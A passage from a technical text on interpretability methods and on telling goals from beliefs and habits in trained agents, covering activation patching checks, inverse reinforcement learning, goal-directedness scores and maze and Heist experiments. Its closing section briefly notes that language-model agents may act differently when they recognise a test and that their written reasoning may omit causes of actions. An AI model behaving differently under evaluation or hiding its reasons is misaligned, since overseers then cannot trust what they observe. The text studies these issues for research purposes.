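The learned direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 removed 140.7 percent of the model's preference, while copying the entire residual stream removed 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a part can do more than the whole that contains it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and let $w$ measure how strongly the output responds to each activation. If the output responds roughly linearly, patching along a direction $d$ changes it by

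$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta),$$

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole site. So a direction exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining directions push the output back.

Take two activations, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole site changes the output by 1, and so does patching along $\Delta$, the direction in which the input changes the activations. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes the output by 1.207, and patching perpendicular to that halfway direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because patching along it also changes the second activation, which the input never changes. If $w$ is instead $(0, 1)$, copying the whole site does nothing, but patching along the new halfway direction still changes the output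 by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, so the one in the GPT-2 experiment and the milder excess can arise from the same geometry.

Which direction a method finds depends on its training objective. Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding the patched network for giving the source run's answer with more confidence. Its solution therefore tends toward the direction with the largest effect. If all inputs share the same direction of $w$, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the average $\Delta$, the largest possible effect is

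$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of copying the whole site. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

They tested this on 90 language tasks and 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Copying the entire last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the correct size of the effect is known. Some direction could exceed this effect in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and the direction trained with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. For a typical model, that direction's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the correct size. When they kept the same starting directions but trained them to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the median difference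 from that effect was 3 percent.

In the middle layers of six smaller models, the researchers compared learned directions with whole-site copies at 18,221 places. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In layer 10, at the word "cherished" in the movie review, the learned direction moved the judgment 0.86 times as far as replacing the whole review did, while copying all the activations there moved it about 0.1 times as far. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had a significant effect but copying the activations did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the effect of replacing the whole input. When they trained directions to match the effect of copying the site, most of the excess effect disappeared.

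A learned direction can be correct even when its effect is larger than the whole-site effect. Makelov and colleagues validated the residual-stream direction in several other ways, and its effect still exceeds that of the whole site. The size of a learned effect is therefore poor evidence about how much the network uses a site. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied language models and edits along straight directions, so their numbers may not carry over to agents that process images. But an experimenter who tries several steering strengths and keeps the one that steers the agent best makes a similar selection by hand.

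### Five checks, in order

The first check below takes the least work. Suppose an experimenter finds a direction within a few channels of a policy network, and patching along it turns the mouse toward a chosen corridor.

She should first copy the entire site from the same source run. If this moves the action scores at least as far as patching the direction does, the direction's effect is no larger than what the network can pass through that site, though it may still depend on a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, for example, copying all three units and patching along $v$ both give 5. If patching the direction moves the scores further than copying the whole site, she should attribute the excess to how she chose the direction. If copying the whole site does nothing, she has no evidence that the network uses the site, even if patching the direction works perfectly. Tanyel and Ayvaz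 recommend repeating the whole-site copy together with one other site, since some sites have an effect only in combination.

Next, she should check whether the edited activations stay in the natural range. Their total size is a poor guide. No input produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$, yet its length of 3.7 falls between the base run's 1.4 and the source run's 7.1. Comparing each unit with its usual values reveals the problem in $h_2$, but a combination of units can be unusual even if every unit looks normal. She can also measure the distance to the nearest natural state, here 2.4 to $(2, 0, 2)$, and compare it with the typical distance between natural states. If the edit passes these checks, its effect probably doesn't come from activations the network never produces, though the interpretation of the site may still be wrong. If it fails, she should repeat the experiment with activations copied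 from real runs. If the effect remains, it didn't depend on leaving the natural range. Otherwise, it was an artifact of the original edit.

The third check is to make equally large edits at random sites. If the chosen site were no better than 20 random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 21 about 5 percent of the time, so beating them all is reasonable evidence that the site is special. If random sites do as well, the behavior probably responds to any disturbance. A trained direction needs a trained control, because training can find effects where random edits find none. She can train directions at sites that shouldn't matter, or in a copy of the network with random weights, as with the unrestricted alignment maps in the previous section. If training succeeds there too, her original result reflects the training more than the site.

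Then she should make the input change the edit is meant to imitate, and compare the action scores at many positions in the maze. She should also run the changed input while holding the site at its original values. Suppose that moving the cheese raises the right turn's score relative to the left's by 6. If the edit alone raises it by 2, and holding the site reduces the cheese's effect from 6 to 4, the site plausibly carries a third of the influence. If holding the site leaves the effect at 6, other parts can replace it. If the edit raises the score by 9, its effect is larger than that of moving the cheese. An edit passes if it reproduces the pattern of changes across positions as well as their average size.

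Finally, she should test the unchanged edit on layouts she didn't use to choose the site or tune the strength. These should have different maze sizes, wall patterns and cheese positions, not just a different random seed. If the effect disappears, the edit fits only the original mazes or encodes a detail of them, such as a position in the picture. If it persists, the finding is more general, but this check can't replace the earlier ones. The misleading direction in GPT-2 also worked on new names and sentences. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments with the two-name task, the learned directions remained inflated on new sentence patterns in every model where they made the comparison.

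| What the analyst sees | Likely causes | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cheese changes the action, and editing one site doesn't | Other sites carry the same information, or the information has moved to another layer | Edit all candidate sites together, then leave out one at a time; patch the same position at every layer |
| The site's own contribution is large, but ablating it hardly matters | Later parts compensate, or the scale of the activations changes | Ablate again while holding later parts at their base-run values |
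| The edit has a weaker effect than the real change | Some information travels elsewhere, or the edit is a poor imitation | Copy the site's activations from a run with the real change |
| The scores shift, but the chosen action stays the same | The site is one of several contributors, or the agent was far from changing its mind | Report both measures and combine the site with others |
| One direction has an effect, and copying the whole site has none | Dormant pathway, or the whole site's effects cancel | Remove the part that later layers ignore; look for inputs that activate the rest |
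| One direction does more than the whole site | The training objective or the tuning favored large effects | Retrain the direction to match the whole-site effect |
| The edit works only at extreme strength | Activations outside the natural range | Use values from real runs and test several strengths |
| Random sites work as well as the chosen one | General disturbance, or a search that succeeds anywhere | Use more controls, and train directions in a network with random weights |
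| The edit fails in new mazes | Overfitting, or a site that encodes a detail of the original mazes | Vary that detail alone and choose the site again on varied mazes |

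## Telling a goal from a belief or a habit

Suppose that editing one activation reliably sends a mouse to whichever square an experimenter picks. The activation could affect where the mouse goes in at least three ways. It may represent where the mouse believes the cheese is, which would make it part of a belief. It may set how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, which would make it part of a goal. Or it may trigger a response that the mouse learned in training and now makes regardless of the outcome, which animal psychologists call a habit. These possibilities would lead to different behavior. A mouse with a false belief about the cheese will change course once something corrects the belief, but a mouse with a different goal won't. A mouse with a habit will keep making the learned response even after it no longer wants the cheese.

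### Two mice that always turn the same way

Two constructed networks show how severe the ambiguity is. Each controls a mouse in a T-maze with cheese in one arm. Let $C$ be the side the cheese is on, $z$ a single activation that encodes that side, and $T$ the turn, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right.

$$\text{Seeker:}\quad z = C,\quad T = z \qquad\qquad \text{Mirrored avoider:}\quad z = -C,\quad T = -z$$

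The seeker registers the cheese where it is and goes there. The avoider registers it in the opposite arm and goes away from that arm. The two reversals cancel, so both mice turn toward the cheese whichever arm the experimenter puts it in.

Patching doesn't distinguish the seeker from the avoider either. If the experimenter copies $z$ from a source run with the cheese on side $C'$, the seeker turns to $C'$. The avoider receives $-C'$ and turns to $-(-C') = C'$. The account "$z$ holds the cheese's side, and the mouse goes there" therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent in both networks, because the experimenter labels each value of $z$ by the input that produces it. Under that labeling, the avoider's $-1$ means "cheese on the right", so the avoider counts as a seeker too. Nothing in a network this small supports reading $-1$ as "left" instead.

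The same problem arises for any agent that weighs outcomes by their probability. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to the world being in state $s$, and let $u(s,a)$ be the value to it of taking action $a$ in that state. It chooses

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,u(s,a).$$

Let $m$ be any one-to-one relabeling of the states, such as swapping left and right, and give a second agent the beliefs $b'(s) = b(m(s))$ and the values $u'(s,a) = u(m(s),a)$. For each action, the second agent's sum contains the same terms as the first agent's in a different order, so the two agents always make the same choice, and behavior in this one task constrains beliefs and values only jointly.

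The experimenter can check her labels against a second use of the same code. Suppose each mouse can also light a lamp above one arm, and both networks choose the lamp by the rule $L = z$.

| Cheese | Seeker's turn | Seeker's lamp | Avoider's turn | Avoider's lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left | left | left | right |
| Right | right | right | right | left |

Now the mice behave differently. Patching shows that $z$ mediates the difference. When we copy $z$ from a run with cheese on side $C'$, both mice turn to $C'$, but the lamp at $C'$ lights for the seeker and the opposite lamp lights for the avoider.

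This still doesn't prove that the avoider perceives the cheese on the wrong side. It might perceive the cheese correctly, want it, and light the wrong lamp. With only two uses of the code, that explanation is simpler, because it requires one reversal (the lamp) while the mirrored-perception explanation requires two (perception and goal). But suppose the mouse also searches side $z$ when the lights are out and sniffs toward side $z$ when the cheese is under a cover. The correct-perception explanation then requires three reversals, while the mirrored-perception explanation still requires two. Each further use that follows the literal value of $z$ adds another reversal to the correct-perception explanation. An experimenter can't make this comparison if the agent uses the information for only one purpose.

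The two-armed maze also can't separate a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that avoids a spot on the opposite side, but a larger space can. In an open room with the cheese halfway to the right wall, the seeker stops at the cheese, while a mouse that wants to be as far as possible from a spot on the left runs all the way to the right wall. Varying the cheese's possible positions therefore separates seeking from plain avoidance. It doesn't separate seeking from always walking to the exact mirror image of the spot the agent registers, because this is a relabeling of the kind in the formula.

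### Many rewards fit one policy

Researchers usually break the tie by fixing one half of the pair and solving for the other. In inverse reinforcement learning, they assume that the agent knows how its environment works and acts optimally in it, and then work out which rewards would make its behavior optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the basic result in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an agent that gets a reward $R(s)$ on arriving in state $s$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, let $P_\pi$ be the same table when the agent follows its policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

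$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality requires the policy's move to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other move would lead to.

Suppose a mouse starts at the junction of a T-maze, turns left or right, and then stays in that arm. If it turns left, the condition on its rewards reduces to $R(\text{left}) \ge R(\text{right})$. With rewards listed in the order junction, left arm, right arm, this holds for $(0, 1, 0)$, a mouse that wants only what is on the left; $(0, 5, 4.9)$, a mouse that likes both arms almost equally; $(100, 0, -1)$, a mouse that loves the junction and mildly dislikes the right arm; and $(0, 0, 0)$, a mouse that is indifferent to all three places.

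Amin and Singh divide the causes of this ambiguity into two kinds, representational and experimental. Representational ambiguity remains whatever experiment is run. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an agent does in any environment, so the rewards $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$ describe the same incentives. The all-zero reward is also consistent with any behavior. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the agent was never in an environment where the candidate rewards lead to different behavior. In the T-maze, the mouse never had to make a choice that would show how it values the junction compared with either arm.

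An experimenter who can redesign the environment can remove the experimental part of the ambiguity. Once she knows which state the agent likes best and which least, she can set their values to 1 and 0. To find the value of a third state, she offers the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. If the agent takes the certain state, its value is at least $p$. If she sets $p$ to the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, so ten choices locate the value to within about 0.001. Amin and Singh prove a more general result. If the experimenter may impose any rules of movement on a fixed set of states, she can recover the reward as fully as anyone could with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If she must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most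 informative one each time comes close to the best possible sequence. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea of testing an agent on several tasks, in order to predict its behavior on new ones.

All of this assumes an optimal agent. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), identifying a goal from behavior requires full observability, an agent that maximizes utility perfectly, perfect generalization to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and they hardly fit the maze network either. Its mouse made a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but did not make a two-square detour in another. That pattern is hard to explain if the mouse values only cheese and the corner, with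 fixed values and a penalty for each step, so the only rewards of this kind that fit may be constant ones. Letting the value of cheese depend on its location could explain the detours, but with enough freedom of this kind, any behavior is optimal for some reward.

The assumption that the agent understands its environment also settles the case of the two mice without evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning would return "wants cheese" for both the seeker and the avoider. That answer correctly predicts which arm they will enter, but it is useless for predicting the avoider's behavior with the lamp.

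### What behavior reveals about an agent's beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the experimenter knows what the agent is trying to maximize. They ask how much the agent's behavior reveals about its beliefs about cause and effect, and hence about what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model and chose the decision that maximizes expected utility $Y$ according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the experimenter has observed it. The experimenter sees the results of every available decision in that environment, including the utility.

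Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Outcomes also depend on blood pressure, which has two levels. The system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. In the original population, 40 percent of patients were at level 1 without the second drug, so their responses are known. The other 60 percent have never been at that level, so their response to either treatment under the second drug is unknown.

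| Treatment | At level 1, good result | At level 1, bad result | Never seen at level 1 | Possible success rate with level fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

Treatment 1 looks better, but the ranges for the two treatments overlap. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree on everything in the original data. In the first, fixing the blood pressure gives success rates of 20 percent for treatment 0 and 80 percent for treatment 1. In the second, the rates are 80 percent for treatment 0 and 40 percent for treatment 1. Two agents, each with one of these models, would have behaved identically so far but would now choose different treatments.

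An experimenter can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. For patients about whom the agent knows nothing more specific, and with $B$ for blood pressure, she can be sure that the agent won't choose $d'$ if there is another decision $d$ with

$$P_d(B{=}1,\,Y{=}1) \;>\; P_{d'}(B{=}1,\,Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d'}(B{=}1).$$

In the example, this would require $0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6$, which is false. If 90 percent of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90 percent of cases and treatment 0 in at most 55 percent, so the choice would be predictable. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact, meaning that when it fails for a decision, there is a model consistent with all the observations in which that decision is best.

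Watching the agent in several altered environments tightens the bounds. If the experimenter knows that something about a variable will change but not how, she cannot rule anything out, however much behavior she has recorded. Even when the environment stays the same, some beliefs cannot be inferred from behavior alone, such as whether the agent thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group. One definition of whether the agent considers its own decisions fair depends on that belief.

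The assumption about known utility matters most for goals. Suppose the agent maximizes a proxy $Y^*$ instead of $Y$. Bellot and colleagues show that if nothing is known about how $Y^*$ relates to $Y$, the observations place no limit on what the agent prefers in a new environment. If a good result on $Y$ implies a good result on $Y^*$ at least 90 percent of the time, the observations give some information. The guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's advantage falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$, on a scale where $-1$ means no information. In training, the CoinRun agent's coin was always by the wall, and a bound of this kind would still allow the agent to run past the coin later.

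Amin and Singh's method thus finds the reward if the agent's beliefs are right, and Bellot and colleagues' method narrows down the beliefs if the reward is known. An experimenter studying an unfamiliar trained network usually knows neither its reward nor whether its beliefs are right.

### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists use a standard experiment called outcome devaluation to tell goals from habits. In the classic version, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. Away from the lever, the researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group came to dislike one food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that disliked the earned pellets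 pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones.

The design depends on running the final test without food. If pressing had still delivered the pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing leads to something nasty. Since no pellets arrived, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. The free pellets control for any general effect of having been ill.

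A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing after the pellet loses its value, because the lever triggers the press regardless of what the pellet is currently worth. Adams found this in 1982 with rats that had made 500 rewarded presses, whereas rats that had made 100 still slowed down when the pellet lost its value. So the same behavior can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit with practice. This effect is less reliable in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to produce it.

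Devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth, and a companion test changes what the action does. Wayne Hershberger reported in 1986 on chicks in a runway where a food cup moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed, so a chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks kept running toward it. If they had done so because they expected it to bring the food nearer, they should have learned that it didn't. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson concluded from such results that researchers can establish intentions in animals only under controlled laboratory conditions, and that walking up to food doesn't show that an animal has an intention.

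Devaluation tests need some adapting for artificial agents. A rat learns to dislike the food during the experiment, but a network with frozen weights and no memory, like the one in the maze, can't learn during a test. Retraining it to dislike cheese might change the rule being tested. The experimenter needs an agent that receives a signal for the outcome's value, such as a hunger reading, or one that can carry new information through an episode in its memory.

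The experimenter must also keep the combination she plans to test out of training. Suppose an agent trains in mazes both hungry and sated, and learns to skip the cheese when sated. It will pass a devaluation test in those mazes, but so would a table that lists "hungry, go" and "sated, don't go". A better design trains the agent to navigate mazes only when hungry, and teaches it what satiety does to the value of cheese only in an open room. If it then ignores the cheese the first time it is sated in a maze, it has combined what it learned in the two places. The grass-sand maze used the same principle, since the informative combination of floor and pill never occurred in ordinary play.

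### Goals as whatever predicts behavior

Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does, a position he called the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes this position as saying that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only describe how well the idea of an agent fits it.

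MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. For a proposed utility function $U$, they predict the agent's choices with a family of policies that favor high-utility actions more or less strongly but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision $D$ in situation $S$, such a policy has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, U(s,d')}},$$

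where $\beta$ measures how consistently the agent pursues $U$. The score compares the best of these predictions with blind guessing among $n$ actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can be calculated for a mouse that moves toward cheese 80 percent of the time, when the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. Let getting the cheese have utility $+1$ and missing it $-1$. The best-fitting $\beta$ is then $\log 2$, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes to the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ for guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice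 between two actions. Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and a mouse whose choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese scores zero.

The score measures how much evidence the behavior gives for pursuit of $U$ over random movement. MacDermott and colleagues note that it is therefore the same whether an agent pursues a utility or flees from it. A mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, with $\beta$ negative, although they mention that attaching a sign would fix this. The sign doesn't distinguish the seeker from the mirrored avoider when they are scored against the real cheese, because both get $+0.69$. Scored against the internal code $z$, the seeker gets $+0.69$ and the avoider $-0.69$, but only if the experimenter has already decided which value of $z$ means "left".

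In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff and a goal region, and enlarged the region step by step. The score for the true reward fell as the goal became easier, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the algorithm could choose its own utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the reward that had shaped the policy.

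They also prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome, so a means can look like an end. For example, a mouse that can influence whether it gets the cheese only by opening a door scores at least as high for opening the door as for getting the cheese.

The score only describes the agent in the situations where researchers measured it, so "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" would score about the same on the CoinRun agent's training levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and causal definitions of agency rely on interventions. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. Hershberger's chicks failed a test of this kind. MacDermott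 and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't allow for degrees of agency, and that the researcher must mark by hand which variables describe mechanisms. The definition also leaves unclear what adapts when the system is a trained network. A network with fixed weights can't change its rule after someone moves the coin, but the training process would have produced a different rule if the coin had been elsewhere.

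Ward and colleagues proposed a related definition of intention in 2024. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, some other action would serve the agent just as well. To test this, an experimenter could deliver the cheese to the mouse wherever it goes. If the mouse still walks to the right arm, it was probably not walking there for the cheese. But the definition depends on what the agent expects as well as what it values. A mouse that doesn't know about the delivery will go right as before, so the experimenter still has to separate its beliefs from its goals.

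### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or want to secure it for later. Each experiment can rule out some descriptions, for instance by replacing the cheese with another piece along the way, but adding a condition to a description always creates a new rival. They also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any. They argue that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every behavior in that grid a score of zero, so this mouse's score doesn't show that it lacks the goal.

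Goals are even harder to infer from behavior when agents interact. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing, depending on what it expects the other mouse to conclude. The calculations behind the behavioral measures become intractable as agents reason more deeply about each other.

They are no more hopeful about detecting goals from a network's internals. The same goal can have many implementations, so a detector that works on one network may fail on another. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result is weaker than they suggest, because networks can arrange their hidden units in many equivalent orders, which makes raw weights hard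 for a generic classifier to interpret. The experiments on the maze and Sokoban networks instead looked at activations within a single network, where researchers can learn what each channel does. The result still counts against hopes for a universal goal detector.

A related argument is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. If only cheese is yellow, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is heading for cheese, even though nothing in its network represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in the brains of real mice that tracked how far along the animal was in a sequence of steps. An animal could reach its goal this way without any cell that represents the goal, so an experimenter who searched for a "goal neuron" would find none and might wrongly conclude that the animal had no goal.

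They conclude that a score of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the framework used to model it, and they would rather study how goal-like behavior arises in realistic simulations. An experimenter can accept most of this and still learn something useful. Whether the mouse "really" wants cheese or yellow things may have no answer, but an experimenter can test whether it will walk up to a yellow sponge, and whether it will do so when sated. The objections apply most strongly to claims that name a goal without saying which changes to the situation would leave the behavior the same.

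### Channel 55 as a belief or a motivation

The same dispute arose on a smaller scale over the maze network. In their 2023 post about it, Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues described channel 55, which they had edited to redirect the mouse, as part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation.

A reader asked why the channel shouldn't be described as encoding the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what should obviously change when someone moves the cheese. One author replied that he counted changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as part of redirecting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place in the maze, where that place follows the cheese when there is cheese. He added that any motivation must consist of operations that look nothing like motivation, so it is natural to look at each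 one and wonder where the motivation is.

Another reply from the team gave a reason that can be tested. Several channels track the cheese, including 42 and 88, but each seems to start a slightly different computation that favors going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. On this view, each channel links the sight of cheese to one particular urge. The edits give this some support. Raising one value in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but the same edit in channel 42 had a very different effect, limited to certain parts of the maze. If all eleven channels encoded the cheese's location interchangeably, the later layers should treat them more alike. But the difference could also arise if the later layers give unequal weight to several copies of one location signal.

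The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts but still worried about control, because changing an agent's beliefs redirects it predictably only while its plans are simple. No one could predict which false belief would make a smart agent with complicated plans put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing the part that holds its values, if such a part exists, might do so reliably. The author agreed that belief edits wouldn't scale and said he cared more about how training builds motivations than about that kind of control.

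The two sides disagree more about what to call the network's code for the cheese's position than about how the network works. They predict the same result for every experiment the team had run, because the code has one known use, as in the constructed mice. Further experiments could distinguish the two views. If channel 55 marks only location, its values around the cheese should be the same across mazes with the cheese in the same place, whether the mouse goes for it or passes it by. If the channel carries something like the strength of the urge, the values should differ, and they should predict the choice at the fork after the experimenter accounts for the cheese's position.

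An experimenter could also test whether the network's critic, the output that estimates future reward, uses channel 55. The test would be to raise a value in the channel at an empty square and see whether the critic's estimate goes up as the mouse approaches that square. If it does, the critic and the output that chooses movements both respond as if the cheese were at the edited square, which favors the belief reading. If only the movements change, the channel looks more like part of the machinery for approaching the cheese. The cheese vector evidence already favors the belief reading, since the vector seems to work by hiding the cheese.

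### An agent that collects keys

A study published in 2026 applied these methods to Heist, a game with several targets from the same collection of generated games as CoinRun and the maze. The agent has to collect up to three keys, use them to open locks of matching colors in the order blue, green, red, and then reach a gem. The researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, by which time it had mastered the game.

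The first finding needed no access to the network's activations. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object at the end of each arm, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. Keys had no use there, so this is close to a test of goal against habit, and the agent acted as if from habit. The agent in the key-door environment did something similar when it fetched the key even though the door was open. The agent in the maze may instead value keys for themselves because it had always needed them to reach the gem. Either way, it doesn't collect them only as a means to the gem.

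The researcher expected the network to have separate channels for separate targets, like the cheese channels of the maze network. Instead, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths. Probes could identify the current target from the third convolutional layer's activations with 99.3 percent accuracy. But the current target is always the next object in a fixed order, so "the agent is after the green key" and "the blue key is gone" are true at the same moments, and the probes' accuracy doesn't show which of the two they detect.

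The researcher then added a single number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. With an offset of $+4.8$, the agent took the green key first instead of the blue one in 94 percent of trials, and it still navigated competently. An offset of $-5.8$ led it to the red key in 52 percent of trials. Steering vectors like the one that hid the cheese had worked far less well.

The study's own analysis suggests that the positive offset gives the agent a false belief about how far it has got and leaves its preferences unchanged. Strongly negative activations mark the areas where the agent still has something to do, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from $-12.6$ at the start of an episode to $-0.8$ near the end. Adding a positive number to every activation therefore makes them resemble those of a later stage, when the agent already has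 the blue key and the green one is next. The negative offset fits this explanation less well. It should make the game look less advanced, yet the agent went for the red key, normally the last, and the researcher could only guess why.

A level with locks could test the belief reading, with the green key behind a closed blue lock and the positive offset applied. An agent that believes it is holding the blue key should walk up to the lock as if it would open. An agent that has come to prefer the green key but still recognizes that it lacks the blue one has reason to fetch the blue key first.

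In another experiment, the researcher set the activations to zero across three of the four arms of the cross maze and left the walls alone. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. So the signal concerns places, and the edit doesn't make the agent lose interest in a particular key. Activations near zero normally mark areas where nothing remains to be done, so this edit too may work by giving the network false information about the maze. Because zero lies within the usual range of these activations, this experiment is the better evidence about how the network ordinarily picks its target.

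The researcher also set single positions in single channels to chosen values, and different values in the same channel drew the agent to different objects. Most of the successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. The study presents these results as information about the structure of the learned weights, not as a reproduction of the network's natural behavior. It also cautions that the offset edit may work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses, even if the edit is reliable and the mechanism behind target selection is real. Nearly all the results come from one checkpoint of one small network in one game. The unedited agent preferred the blue key in a maze without locks. This finding doesn't depend on how the edits work, and of all the findings it bears most directly on the agent's goal.

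## Evidence about the goals of language-model agents

The maze mouse can show its goal only by where it goes. A language-model agent usually starts from a written instruction and often writes out its reasoning before each action. It may also notice that it is in an experiment. Researchers therefore have more to change and more to read, but also new ways to misjudge the agent's motive.

A language-model agent's prompt states part of its goal, so an experimenter can change the goal by rewriting a sentence. But the agent's behavior also reflects tendencies from training, such as keeping answers short. If it ignores an instruction, the cause may be an aim it acquired in training or a conflicting instruction in the same prompt.

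A language-model agent's written reasoning is an output of the network and also part of the input to its next steps, so it lies causally between the prompt and the action. It sometimes contains an explanation that nobody had thought to test, but it may omit some causes of the action.

Test awareness threatens behavioral evidence in particular. If a model takes a scenario for a test, its behavior shows how it acts in tests, and it might act differently in a situation it takes to be real.

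### Unable or unwilling

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may lack the skill to build a better one, or it may not be using the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing each skill on its own and working out how well the model would do if it used all of them fully. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

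where $R$ is the result of the task. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its skills allow, even if the result is poor, and 0 means that it did no better than random choices.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. It can measure each block any number of times, and the prompt mentions that repeated measurements help. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. With blocks of 9 and 9.5 centimeters, a model that measures each once will misjudge which is taller about 35 percent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces that to about 13 percent.

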